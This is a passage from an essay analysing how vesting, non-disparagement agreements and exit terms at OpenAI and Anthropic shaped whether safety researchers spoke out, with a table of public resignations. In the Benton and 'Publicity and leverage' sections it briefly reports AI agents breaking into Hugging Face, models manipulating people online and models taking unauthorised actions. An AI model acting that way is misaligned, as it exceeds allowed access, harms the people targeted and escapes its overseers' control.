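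How much existing wealth weakens the effect of vesting depends on how people judge a loss. If two researchers would each forfeit $7.5 million by leaving, the one with $1 million in savings would give up 88% of what they would otherwise have had, and the one with $30 million would give up 20%. The second is much freer to leave if people care about their standard of living, but both may stay if people think mainly of the amount. Jacob Coxon's decision to forgo Anthropic shares shows that some people put other things ahead of either.

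Shares that can't be sold yet give their owner much less freedom than cash. Someone with $30 million in locked-up shares can't spend the money and would lose $3 million if a warning cut the price by 10%. Once the shares can be sold, selling them and investing the proceeds elsewhere solves both problems. But staff who expect the company's value to keep rising may not want to sell, so the people with the most faith in the company may have the most to lose from criticising it.

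Rich researchers can also leave quietly. In *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To an Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, Palazzolo raised the possibility that employees would leave on the day trading began. If the researchers most worried about safety retire early and say nothing, the lab loses its best-placed critics, much as the Nigerian railway lost the customers who might have complained. But people who stay after they could afford to retire presumably care about the work, and they may be harder to silence with money.

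Anthropic's staggered lock-up could partly test whether difficulty in selling shares keeps people quiet. If it does, long-serving researchers should become more willing to object or resign publicly after the lock-up releases in early 2027. Recent recruits should change much less, because most of their shares will still be unvested. If many long-serving staff instead resign silently, that would suggest that wealth mainly helps people leave.

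## Non-disparagement agreements and the threat to cancel vested equity

People who leave a company normally keep their vested equity. Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees they might lose theirs unless they signed a contract barring them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at the news site Vox, revealed the practice in two reports that month and published the most important documents.

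### What OpenAI asked people to sign

At the time, OpenAI paid staff partly in "profit participation units" instead of ordinary shares. Departing staff received a letter requiring them to sign a "release of claims" within 60 days to keep any vested units. Such a release is usually a promise not to sue the employer, but Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that OpenAI's version also banned signers from criticizing the company for life and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the terms could lose all their vested equity.

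*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the main clauses of OpenAI's agreement. Signers promised not to make "disparaging" or "derogatory" statements, which can include true ones, in a way calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. They also accepted liability for all damage to OpenAI from a breach, so a critic could in principle owe more than their vested equity was worth.

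Another clause barred them from interfering with OpenAI's relationships with employees, suppliers and investors. According to the post, this covered almost anything that might hurt the business. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee who had signed one of the agreements, thought the clause only stopped people from stealing the company's business relationships. Someone who wanted to warn an investor about a safety problem would have had to guess which interpretation a court would accept.

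In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days instead of 60, which left little time to find an employment lawyer and make a decision about millions of dollars. When one person asked for another week to study the papers, a company representative replied that OpenAI needed the signature within seven days. Another person asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity".

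One former employee turned down the first agreement and sought legal advice. OpenAI then stopped mentioning cancellation of his units and wrote that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. He would have kept the units but had no practical way to sell them. Even people on good terms with the company had few chances to sell. According to CNBC, OpenAI had held only three rounds of sales by June 2024, with almost two years between the first and the second, and former staff typically sold months after current staff.

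OpenAI based these powers on the incorporation documents of the company that managed its equity. Vox found a clause that let OpenAI decide who could sell in a tender offer. Another let it reduce any dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero, at its "sole and absolute discretion". A researcher whom OpenAI fired after an argument about a release could therefore have lost their job, unvested units and vested units. In the earlier inequality, the chances of losing the job and losing vested shares are separate, but under this clause losing the job could lead to losing the shares.

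### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in April 2024, having lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it tried to build AI systems generally smarter than humans. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which put his vested equity at risk. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* valued the equity at about $2 million, and Kokotajlo guessed that it was at least 85% of his family's net worth.

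He said he wanted to be able to criticise the company later but wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. The same uncertainty helps explain why so many others signed. Suppose someone with $2 million of vested units thinks there is a 20% chance they will ever have something important to say about the company. Refusing to sign makes sense only if being free to speak on that occasion would be worth at least $10 million to them. Most people who leave a job don't expect to need that freedom, so they may sign it away before finding out that they do.

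*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* lists three former employees besides Kokotajlo who either had not signed the agreement or had never received it, so OpenAI did not apply the terms to everyone. Because Kokotajlo had refused to sign, he could publicly confirm what leaving had cost him, at a time when most people who knew about the terms had promised not to mention them.

He may not have lost the money in the end. Piper first reported that he had to surrender the equity, but OpenAI later said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested units, whether or not they had signed.

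### The apology and the release

Piper's first report appeared on 17 May 2024. The next day Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and never would. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and said, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

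Piper's second report, on 22 May, showed executives' signatures on the documents. Kwon had signed a letter with the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the agreement that contained the ban on criticism. Altman had signed the incorporation documents in April 2023. His signature doesn't quite show that he knew about the provision, as Gizmodo suggested, because chief executives sign long legal documents they have not read closely. Kwon's letter is harder to explain, since it stated the condition in one plain sentence. Some people at OpenAI certainly knew what the provision was for, because they were using it that spring to hurry people into signing.

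Staff questioned Altman, Kwon and Lightcap about the agreements at a company meeting on the day of the second report, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). A day later OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units". It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most former staff from it, keeping it only for those with "mutual" agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee.

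So OpenAI dropped a policy that had lasted about five years in six days. This fits the earlier account of when a lab gives in to pressure. OpenAI had never used the power to cancel units, so giving it up cost no money, while keeping it would have alarmed every employee with vested equity. Staff who wanted the terms gone were defending their own savings and had the press on their side. A researcher who wants to delay a model is asking for something that would cost the lab much more, and colleagues may not support the request if it could lower the value of their shares.

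### Doubts about who was free to speak

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI had released "a majority" of past employees. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, and at first found only five who had said publicly that OpenAI had released them. It suggested that the company had not written to everyone.

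Piper disagreed in a comment under the post. About half a dozen former employees had spoken to her before the release, and all of them later told her that OpenAI had released them. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and didn't get the email, except people with mutual agreements, a group that she said included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and probably Anthropic's leaders. People who had signed before 2019 did not always get the email, but those she knew of could get a release by asking.

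Her evidence is better than the count of public statements, because most people have no reason to announce that they are now free to criticize a former employer. Some of the emails released the recipient from the ban, but others said only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" it, an intention the company could later change. One signer pointed out that the original agreement allowed changes only in a document that both sides had signed.

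Another former employee wanted to tell people about the release but realised that it did not lift the ban on mentioning the agreement. They wrote to HR for permission and spoke up only after receiving it.

OpenAI still controlled who could sell units after it promised not to cancel them. A month later, it promised to treat current and former staff equally in tender offers and reversed a provision that could have let it force people to sell back their shares, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024).

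### How an unused threat can silence people

Altman's statement that OpenAI never took back any equity may be true, but it is little evidence of whether the threat worked. If everyone signs and stays quiet, the company has nobody to punish, so a perfectly effective threat could result in no cancellations, just like a threat that nobody believed. OpenAI also had a reason not to carry out the threat, since a dispute over cancelled units could have made the secret terms public.

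Vox reported that most former employees who received the papers gave in to the pressure, but its account relied on the people and documents that reached Piper and may not describe everyone.

For someone who has already left, the earlier inequality simplifies to p × B > c × C. Suppose their vested shares (C) are worth $2 million and changing the lab's decision (B) is worth $3 million to them. If they see a 50% chance of losing the shares (c), they need at least a 33% chance of changing the decision (p) to justify speaking out. If they see only a 5% chance of losing the shares, they need about a 3% chance of changing the decision, so a threat that former employees barely believe would deter few warnings about serious risks.

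The number of frontier labs isn't a factor in this version of the calculation. Kokotajlo would have faced the same choice if fifty companies had wanted to hire him, unless one of them had offered to replace the $2 million.

However, one signer who went on to work at METR wrote, in another comment under the LessWrong post, that fear of a financial penalty had never affected their decisions. They had assumed the ban didn't cover reasonable criticism, and it had never occurred to them that OpenAI could take back their equity, all of which they had since sold. They thought signing had probably had some effect, but only because they wanted a reputation for keeping agreements, so that labs would trust them with confidential information.

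This person thought other pressures on researchers were stronger. An ordinary non-disclosure agreement already covers anything they saw inside the company, so a non-disparagement agreement further restricts only criticism based on public information. Labs can also punish critics informally, such as by being less willing to collaborate on research or by making life harder for the critics' friends who still work there. And many researchers want to be seen as neutral experts, not campaigners.

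The informal punishments probably depend more on concentration than the equity threat does. An outside tester who offends one of a handful of labs may lose access to a large share of frontier models, but would lose much less if there were fifty labs.

### Whether the terms would have held up in court

*Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes an argument from general principles of contract law that the agreement was completely unenforceable. A valid contract needs a shared understanding of what the parties are agreeing to, and one side can't add new terms later without promising something in return. OpenAI's staff had agreed when they joined that they would sign a general release on leaving. The company then presented them with a lifelong ban on criticism and offered only equity they had already earned in exchange. The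 person who made the argument said they had not seen the contracts or researched California law.

*Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, from the same forum, suggests a way around the ban, though its writer was not a lawyer. If the joining papers required only "a general release", a departing employee could meet the condition without promising silence by having a lawyer draft a plain release and signing that. The idea is clever, but an employee with a week to decide and $2 million at stake would have needed unusual confidence to try it.

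Experts were more definite about the threat to cancel vested equity. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that it was "egregious and unusual". Some US statutes also void contract terms of this kind.

Even so, a ban that would probably fail in court can keep people quiet, because fighting it costs money. Suppose a former researcher thinks OpenAI would have a 10% chance of winning $2 million from them and that defending the case would cost $200,000. Being sued would then cost them $400,000 on average. If they think there is a 5% chance that the company would sue, each act of criticism has an expected cost of $20,000. That wouldn't deter someone who believed a model might kill people, but it could easily deter someone from giving a journalist a frank answer about how the company treats its safety team, and outsiders learn a lot from answers like that.

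The METR researcher doubted that OpenAI would ever sue a former employee over a reasonable safety criticism, since doing so would plainly be against its own interests. That seems right. But because OpenAI controlled its tender offers, it could have excluded a former employee from a sale without going to court, and that person would then have had to sue.

### What secrecy hides

The ban on mentioning the agreement caused a separate harm by making silence misleading. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab has a serious safety problem, and then five safety researchers leave. Each would have a 30% chance of saying so publicly if there were a problem, and would say nothing if there weren't. If they are free to speak, the chance that all five stay silent despite a problem is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so their silence should lower the outsider's estimate of the chance of a problem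 from 50% to about 14%.

If all five have signed a ban and will obey it, their silence is uninformative and the estimate should stay at 50%. But an outsider who doesn't know about the ban will still lower the estimate to 14%.

Colleagues can make the same mistake. OpenAI presented the terms when people left, so many current staff didn't know that friends who had stopped talking about the company might have promised to stay quiet. A researcher with private doubts could conclude from this silence that nobody else shared those doubts. That makes it harder to find allies, and the models of organising and whistleblowing described earlier suggest that allies matter a great deal.

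Secrecy also prevents labs from competing over exit terms. A researcher with three job offers could choose the lab that lets former staff criticize it, but only if they know which one that is. Researchers have the most bargaining power before they accept an offer, but they learn about secret exit terms only after they have lost that power.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* proposed, as a partial remedy, that former employees who were free to speak say so publicly, which would make the silence of the others more noticeable. The idea comes from internet companies that publish a statement saying they have never received a secret government demand for customer data, and delete it if one arrives. The method is weak if many people who are free to speak don't bother to say so, as seems to have happened here.

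The post's main concern was former OpenAI staff who now tested AI models or advised governments on them, though it was unclear which of them had signed. Because there are few frontier labs, many of the people qualified to judge a lab's models used to work there. Hilton replied that such jobs seldom involve criticising a company in public, and that several of them require people to give up their shares. But he agreed that OpenAI should not have used the agreements so widely.

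### Evidence from laws that limit non-disclosure agreements

Most private-sector employers in the United States, not just AI companies, now use non-disclosure or non-disparagement agreements, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark*. *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026) provides the best evidence on their effects.

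From 2019, three US states passed laws that stopped companies from using non-disclosure agreements to hide unlawful conduct at work. Sockin and colleagues examined whether the laws affected reviews on Glassdoor, a website where workers rate their employers. If the agreements had been suppressing criticism, reviews should have become more negative once the laws took effect.

In the 2022 version of the paper, Sockin and colleagues estimated that the laws lowered companies' average ratings by about 5%, or a little under a fifth of a star for a company rated 3.5 out of five. Workers wrote more negative reviews and filed more work-related complaints with federal agencies. People who gave negative information also became less likely to hide details about themselves, which suggests that they were less afraid of retaliation.

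The drop is small, but the average includes workers who had nothing bad to report and people who had never signed an agreement. The effect on those who had been holding something back could be much larger. It is hard to say which part of the laws caused the drop, because the laws also strengthened protection against retaliation. Workers might have spoken up because the contract no longer applied or because the employer could no longer safely punish them.

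Sockin and colleagues argue that silence harms others besides the worker who signs, because job seekers can't tell good employers from bad ones and good employers find it harder to stand out. Among frontier labs, a careful company could get no credit with recruits because its rivals' former staff aren't allowed to describe what they saw.

Similar laws seem to have changed what journalists could find out. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) compared companies affected by state laws that weakened non-disclosure agreements about misconduct with unaffected companies. The affected companies appeared in the news more often afterwards, mainly in articles about legal trouble and corporate social responsibility. The articles were also more negative, and share prices reacted to them more strongly. The increase was concentrated among large employers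 that already attracted a lot of press attention. Frontier labs attract press attention, but most employ far fewer people than the largest companies.

Both studies are good evidence that these contracts keep real information from the public. But a similar law would probably help safety researchers less than the studies suggest. The laws protected people who disclosed unlawful conduct, and releasing a model after too little testing may be legal. Also, Glassdoor reviews are anonymous, while a detailed warning about an unreleased model could often have come from only a few people. Its author would still have to fear informal punishment.

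### Anthropic's severance agreements

Soon after the OpenAI reports, a critic of Anthropic alleged that it too had used secret non-disparagement terms. Citing private information, the critic said the company had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to criticise it or reveal the promise. The critic knew of no case in which Anthropic had withheld vested equity.

Several current employees replied that they had signed no such agreement. This was weak evidence, because they might see the terms only on leaving, as OpenAI's staff had. A former employee who left in June 2023 said that Anthropic had never offered them such an agreement. That is also consistent with the allegation if the company used the terms only for some departures.

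Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, then confirmed much of it. Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements, which offer departing staff money in return for promises, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. It began removing them on 1 June 2024. McCandlish said that the company had never linked the terms to vested equity and that anyone who had signed was free to say so. He also said that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns, but would still honour mutual agreements.

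McCandlish also said he regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. The critic objected that the ones they knew of clearly forbade it. McCandlish later added that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential agreement.

These terms were much milder than OpenAI's. Someone who turns down $100,000 of severance pay gives up money they had not yet earned, and a researcher whom other labs want to hire can probably afford to do that. OpenAI threatened to take away equity people already owned, which could be worth far more. Leopold Aschenbrenner's case falls in between. By his own account, OpenAI fired him shortly before his vesting cliff and offered him equity worth close to $1 million if he signed the exit papers, which he refused to do. He did not yet own that equity, but few people would find it easy to turn down.

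Non-disparagement terms in severance agreements also have a reasonable defence. Someone who has lost their job may have an incomplete or unfair view of why, and the company often can't respond publicly without revealing private information about them or their colleagues. One start-up founder said both severance templates they had received, one from an investor and one from a law firm, banned disparagement and included a secrecy clause.

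But a company with that worry could ask for much less. It could pay a dismissed employee not to complain about the dismissal, and let them tell people about the promise. It has no obvious need to stop them criticising its safety testing three years later.

### What the labs require in 2026

Anthropic has since formalized its position in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The version that took effect in July 2026 rules out any non-disparagement obligation that could discourage employees, candidates or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. If Anthropic offers an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, the clause can't prevent people from raising those concerns or revealing that it exists.

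Anthropic's commitment deals with the two worst features of OpenAI's old terms, but it has limits. Anthropic could still pay someone not to criticise it on other subjects, and people may disagree about whether some criticism counts as a safety concern, such as a former employee's claim that executives misled the board about a product. The commitment also does not mention non-disclosure agreements, so a former researcher could call a model dangerous but might not be free to publish the test results that show it. The board can also change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, although Anthropic promises to publish any changes.

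As far as is publicly known, OpenAI's 2024 promises still stand. In July 2026, Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) that AI labs capture only a fraction of the value their models create. At the time, a "huge proportion" of his net worth was in vested OpenAI equity that he could not yet sell. He was worried about what would happen to it but gave the interview anyway. This is one person talking about business, so it doesn't show that a former safety researcher would feel equally free to talk about a dangerous model.

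Much less is publicly known about exit terms at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In 2024, a former OpenAI employee who had also worked for Alphabet mentioned that he was under a time-limited "nonsolicit" clause from Alphabet, normally a promise not to recruit former colleagues, and called it far more normal than OpenAI's terms. Shares in these labs or their parent companies trade publicly, so the labs cannot threaten to exclude people from tender offers as OpenAI did. They could still use non-disparagement terms in severance agreements. The lack of a scandal is not much reassurance, because OpenAI's terms stayed out of the news for about five years. A researcher with offers from several labs would do well to ask each one for its exit papers before choosing.

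## Researchers who resigned in public and what followed

Researchers left frontier labs over safety both before and after Kokotajlo. A group of OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic, and by 2026 Anthropic was losing people who thought it was racing too. The table compares the best-known cases, with a dash where little is public.

| Who left | Main concern | Objections before leaving | Shares at stake | Next step | What the company did |
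|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders, from OpenAI, 2020–21 | Leaders took safety too lightly | Disagreements with leaders | Some may have kept OpenAI shares | Founded Anthropic | No known change of course |
| Jan Leike, from OpenAI, May 2024 | Products came before safety | Long dispute over priorities | — | Joined Anthropic | Broke up his team, then set up a board safety committee |
| Mrinank Sharma, from Anthropic, February 2026 | Difficulty of acting on values | — | — | Hoped to study poetry | Thanked him and said he was not head of safety |
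| Zoë Hitzig, from OpenAI, February 2026 | Advertising and manipulation of users | — | — | — | — |
| Joe Benton, from Anthropic, and Josh Engels, from Google DeepMind, August–September 2026 | AI is advancing faster than safeguards | — | — | Joining METR | — |
| Jacob Coxon, from Anthropic, September 2026 | Labs are racing towards self-improving AI | — | Gave up all his Anthropic shares, kept OpenAI equity | Campaigning | Chief executive called for slower progress, but no halt |

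Most of these researchers have said little in public about what they asked for before they left. This is a serious gap in the public record, because researchers have the best chance of changing a decision while the lab can still hope to keep them.

### Leaving OpenAI, 2020 to 2024

The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei led the group that left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), several former employees say the group left mainly because its members thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted to control such a powerful technology. Some also mention personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman. The departure was therefore partly about safety and partly about who should be in charge, and people who quit often care about both.

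No public evidence shows that OpenAI changed any decision in order to keep the employees who left to found Anthropic. Unlike an ordinary resignation, their departure created another employer for safety researchers, and Jan Leike moved there from OpenAI three years later.

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Both left in the same week of May 2024. When Leike resigned, he wrote on X that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He went to Anthropic, and Sutskever soon started his own company.

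Leike's is the clearest case here of someone who objected inside first. He held a senior job and wanted computing power that OpenAI could have given him, and another frontier lab hired him within weeks. A good outside option should have given him leverage, but OpenAI let him leave and broke up the team. OpenAI may have decided, as the government can in Clark and colleagues' model, that the computing power was worth more to it than Leike was.

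Later that month OpenAI set up a board safety committee, with Altman as a member, and announced in the same statement that it had begun training its next frontier model. The resignations may have prompted the committee, but it was a much smaller concession than the computing power Leike had wanted.

### The resignations of February 2026

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team. In the resignation letter he posted on 9 February 2026, he warned that "the world is in peril" and said he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. CNN (2026) called the letter cryptic and noted that it referred only vaguely to Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it was grateful for his work, and pointed out that he was not its head of safety and had not run its broader safeguards.

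In the letter, which VKTR reprinted, Sharma also praised his colleagues' willingness to make difficult decisions and wrote that he had achieved what he wanted at the company, including research on why models flatter their users. He hoped to study poetry. The letter contained nothing that a manager or regulator could have acted on to address whatever had troubled him.

Zoë Hitzig gave more specific reasons for leaving OpenAI. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that she announced her resignation that week in a *New York Times* essay, citing "deep reservations" about the company's advertising plans and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users. Readers could at least check later whether OpenAI had changed its advertising plans.

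The same article mentioned two co-founders of xAI who had quit within 24 hours of each other. ABC15 reported the week's departures alongside the backlash over xAI's chatbot, Grok, which had produced explicit and antisemitic content. But the timing is weak evidence that the co-founders left because of the scandal, so neither belongs in the table without a stated safety complaint.

### From the labs to METR

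Joe Benton led a safety research team at Anthropic, and Josh Engels worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind. Both decided to join METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, to investigate incidents in which AI systems stray from their instructions. Benton left about a week and a half before Jacob Coxon, whose resignation prompted Benton to explain his reasons sooner. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) presented both departures as coming days after Coxon's, which was wrong in Benton's case.

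*Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that summer, and Anthropic's models had manipulated people on the internet. Benton thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's partly through luck.

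He described safety researchers who want to do right but feel trapped. If their company stops, less conscientious people take its place, and if it continues, they may take part in enormous harm. Hirschman thought the same reasoning could keep officials in a government whose war they opposed.

Benton wanted labs to report safety incidents and near-misses, publish more about how fast their models are improving, and submit to independent assessment. He thought even holding progress at its present pace could be a win. He named competition law as one obstacle, because companies that agreed to restrain themselves together might be breaking it. A handful of labs could reach such an agreement more easily than fifty could, so the concentration that may weaken researchers could also make it easier to achieve what some of them want.

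Both men's moves show that an experienced safety researcher can leave a lab and continue closely related work, but neither move is evidence that Anthropic or Google changed a decision.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. He was 27 and worked on making models more capable, not on safety. His area was pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and he had spent three years on it, mostly at OpenAI.

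The researcher wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people that can build still better AI. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that he accused OpenAI's staff of not having absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to reach superintelligence first.

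Coxon added that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his claim that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately". He suggested the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable.

The next day he told Mills (2026), in an interview for *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He was worried about what would come next, because he thought a company under pressure to race has to cut corners in overseeing its models. He also thought paranoia about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pressing on.

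Coxon called the company irresponsible but also said he never saw it compromise safety, which is consistent if his complaint was about taking part in the race at all. That makes him an unusual whistleblower, because his evidence was what his colleagues believed and where he expected competition to lead, rather than a cancelled test or a false report. The company could have met his complaint only by leaving the race, or at least slowing it, so a manager could not have kept him by adding a week of testing to the next release.

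Coxon told Mills that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that staff there had to stay six months before any shares vested. If his grant had resembled the earlier $6 million example, with a six-month cliff, staying two more months would have given him $750,000. He said he no longer stood to gain if Anthropic's valuation rose. He kept equity in OpenAI, which gave him some financial security, but he criticised OpenAI just as harshly, and a pause in AI development would probably have reduced the value of that equity too. OpenAI's 2024 promise not to cancel vested equity presumably made it safer for him to criticise the company.

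Critics attacked Coxon for his short stay at Anthropic. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) quotes the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that Coxon had reached such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job". In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) cites a report that Coxon joined in July, which would put his stay at about two months. Even by Coxon's own figure, he had little time to learn how Anthropic makes decisions, though his view of OpenAI rested on much longer experience.

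Others rejected the warning itself. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called the idea that extinction might be near "absolutely preposterous" and thought that working inside the labs had distorted Coxon's judgement. Some suspected a marketing ploy. Sceptics also noticed that the *Wall Street Journal* had published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, so he had clearly planned the publicity. That has little bearing on whether he was right, and anyone who gives up a job to deliver a warning has good reason to make sure people hear it.

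The first post had 169 million views within five days. paddo puts Leike's resignation at 6 million views and Sharma's at about 1 million. (One person can account for several views.) paddo thinks Coxon's post reached so many people because colleagues still at Anthropic publicly backed him. That probably helped, but the summer's hacking incidents had also made the public more willing to believe such a warning.

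Politicians responded quickly. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence (Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026), though paddo says he was already drafting one. Senator Ted Cruz called the posts "scary as hell".

Anthropic first issued a statement about the strength of its safeguards. Four days after the resignation, Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that spending an extra year or two making AI safer before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). He repeated the call to slow down in an interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), and told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

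Coxon and Amodei agreed about the danger but not about the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. Coxon thought a private company should not start the final stage of AI development on its own authority. As paddo reads Amodei's plan, Anthropic would still set its own pace and invite outside evaluators to watch. paddo concludes that Amodei gave up nothing by agreeing with Coxon.

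Coxon kept campaigning. On 19 November, the day Anthropic listed, he told more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters that the labs should stop working on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He said that for every person there, hundreds of thousands more would have come if they knew what was happening, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市当天遭抗议，前研究员考克森呼吁禁止AI递归自我改进* (2026). A ban on recursive self-improvement would be narrower than a ban on all improvements to models, and easier for a government to write into law.

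### Publicity and leverage

We can credit a departure with changing a lab's conduct only if we know what the lab would have done otherwise. Amodei might have published something like his essay that autumn without Coxon, though it appeared so soon after Coxon's posts that the two look connected. More than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had already signed a letter in July asking for tools to slow automated AI development. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had also already taken steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions. The essay opened with self-improving AI and the attack on Hugging Face.

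Coxon may well have affected when Amodei spoke and how strongly. But there is no public evidence that his resignation, or any other in the table, changed a company's conduct, for example by leading it to delay a model or add a test. The closest case is the board committee OpenAI formed after Leike left, which was not what he had asked for.

A public resignation can still put pressure on a lab, because the lab may worry that other researchers will leave too. Suppose it makes 20 of them each 5 percentage points more likely to leave, and each loss would cost the lab $5 million. The expected cost of these further departures is $5 million, even if the person who resigned was easy to replace. The lab would then have a reason to spend up to that amount on concessions that reassured the 20. But an essay by the chief executive may be enough to reassure them, and it costs much less than delaying a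 model.

This may be how Coxon mattered most. After four months he can't have been hard to replace, at least compared with someone who had spent years building Anthropic's models. But many colleagues shared his complaint, and Amodei's reply addressed them as well as the public.

Sharma's exit put less pressure on Anthropic because his letter was vague and gave colleagues and outsiders no specific demand to repeat. Hitzig named a specific practice but left after OpenAI had formed its plans. Unless something changed in private, the only result at each company was the loss of an internal critic.

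### Another careful lab or another competitor?

Researchers who leave to join or start a rival often hope to change the industry by example. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants a "race to the top on safety", in which it proves that a careful lab can succeed and other labs compete to be careful too.

Public resignations could put pressure on AI companies through recruitment. After Leike's move, Fortune (2024) argued that engineers might avoid companies they considered reckless, partly because they feared sharing the blame for any harm. Anthropic had been the main beneficiary, and a rival that wanted the same people would have a reason to improve its safety practices.

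The labs' safety policies offer some evidence of imitation. Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which requires stricter precautions as models become more capable, in September 2023. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The order fits Anthropic's account, although governments and outside researchers were urging all the labs to adopt such policies at the time. Publishing a policy also requires little sacrifice. It would be much stronger evidence if a rival held back a finished model because Anthropic had held back one of its own.

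Critics think Anthropic has made the race worse. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider it the company most likely "to get everyone killed". *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)* (Raemon, 2026) suggests that OpenAI would be less committed to self-improving AI if Anthropic were less committed to it. Raemon calls this a current impression, and Adler was reporting other people's beliefs. Neither can show what OpenAI would have done without Anthropic, when it would still have competed with Google, Meta and xAI.

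Both effects could be real, so their relative size matters. Suppose four labs each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, for a total of about 4%. A more careful fifth lab, with half that risk, adds half a percentage point. To bring the total back to 4%, the fifth lab's example would have to cut the risk at each of the other four by an eighth, to 0.875%. If the extra competition had first made those four hurry and raised their risk to 1.25% each, the fifth lab's example would have to cut that risk by 30%.

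So a new lab can be the safest in the industry and still make the world less safe by adding competition, which copying a few documents probably doesn't offset. But this comparison leaves out that a fifth lab gives staff at the other four another place they could work.

A new lab may also draw objectors away from existing labs. Coxon found that people at Anthropic understood the stakes and people at OpenAI did not. He may have judged OpenAI unfairly, but the difference he described is what one would expect if the staff most worried about safety had spent five years moving from OpenAI to Anthropic. Those moves would have helped make Anthropic more cautious while leaving OpenAI with fewer people to object, which is the danger Hirschman saw in easy exit.

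Moving to METR doesn't add a competitor, but it does take a critic out of the lab. Whether Benton and Engels gain influence therefore depends on whether the labs or the public act on METR's findings.

### The people these cases leave out

Public resignations can't show how common silence is. If ten researchers resign in public in one year, they could be half of the 20 who had equally serious worries or 1% of 1,000, and the news coverage would be the same.

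The cases can also mislead about why people stay quiet. Suppose 100 worried researchers would lose little money by resigning in public and another 100 would lose a lot. If 10% of the first group and 1% of the second resign publicly, ten of the 11 public cases involve people with little money to lose. Someone who interviewed all 11 might hear that money hardly affected their decisions, even though the prospect of a large loss had cut the rate of public resignation by 90%.

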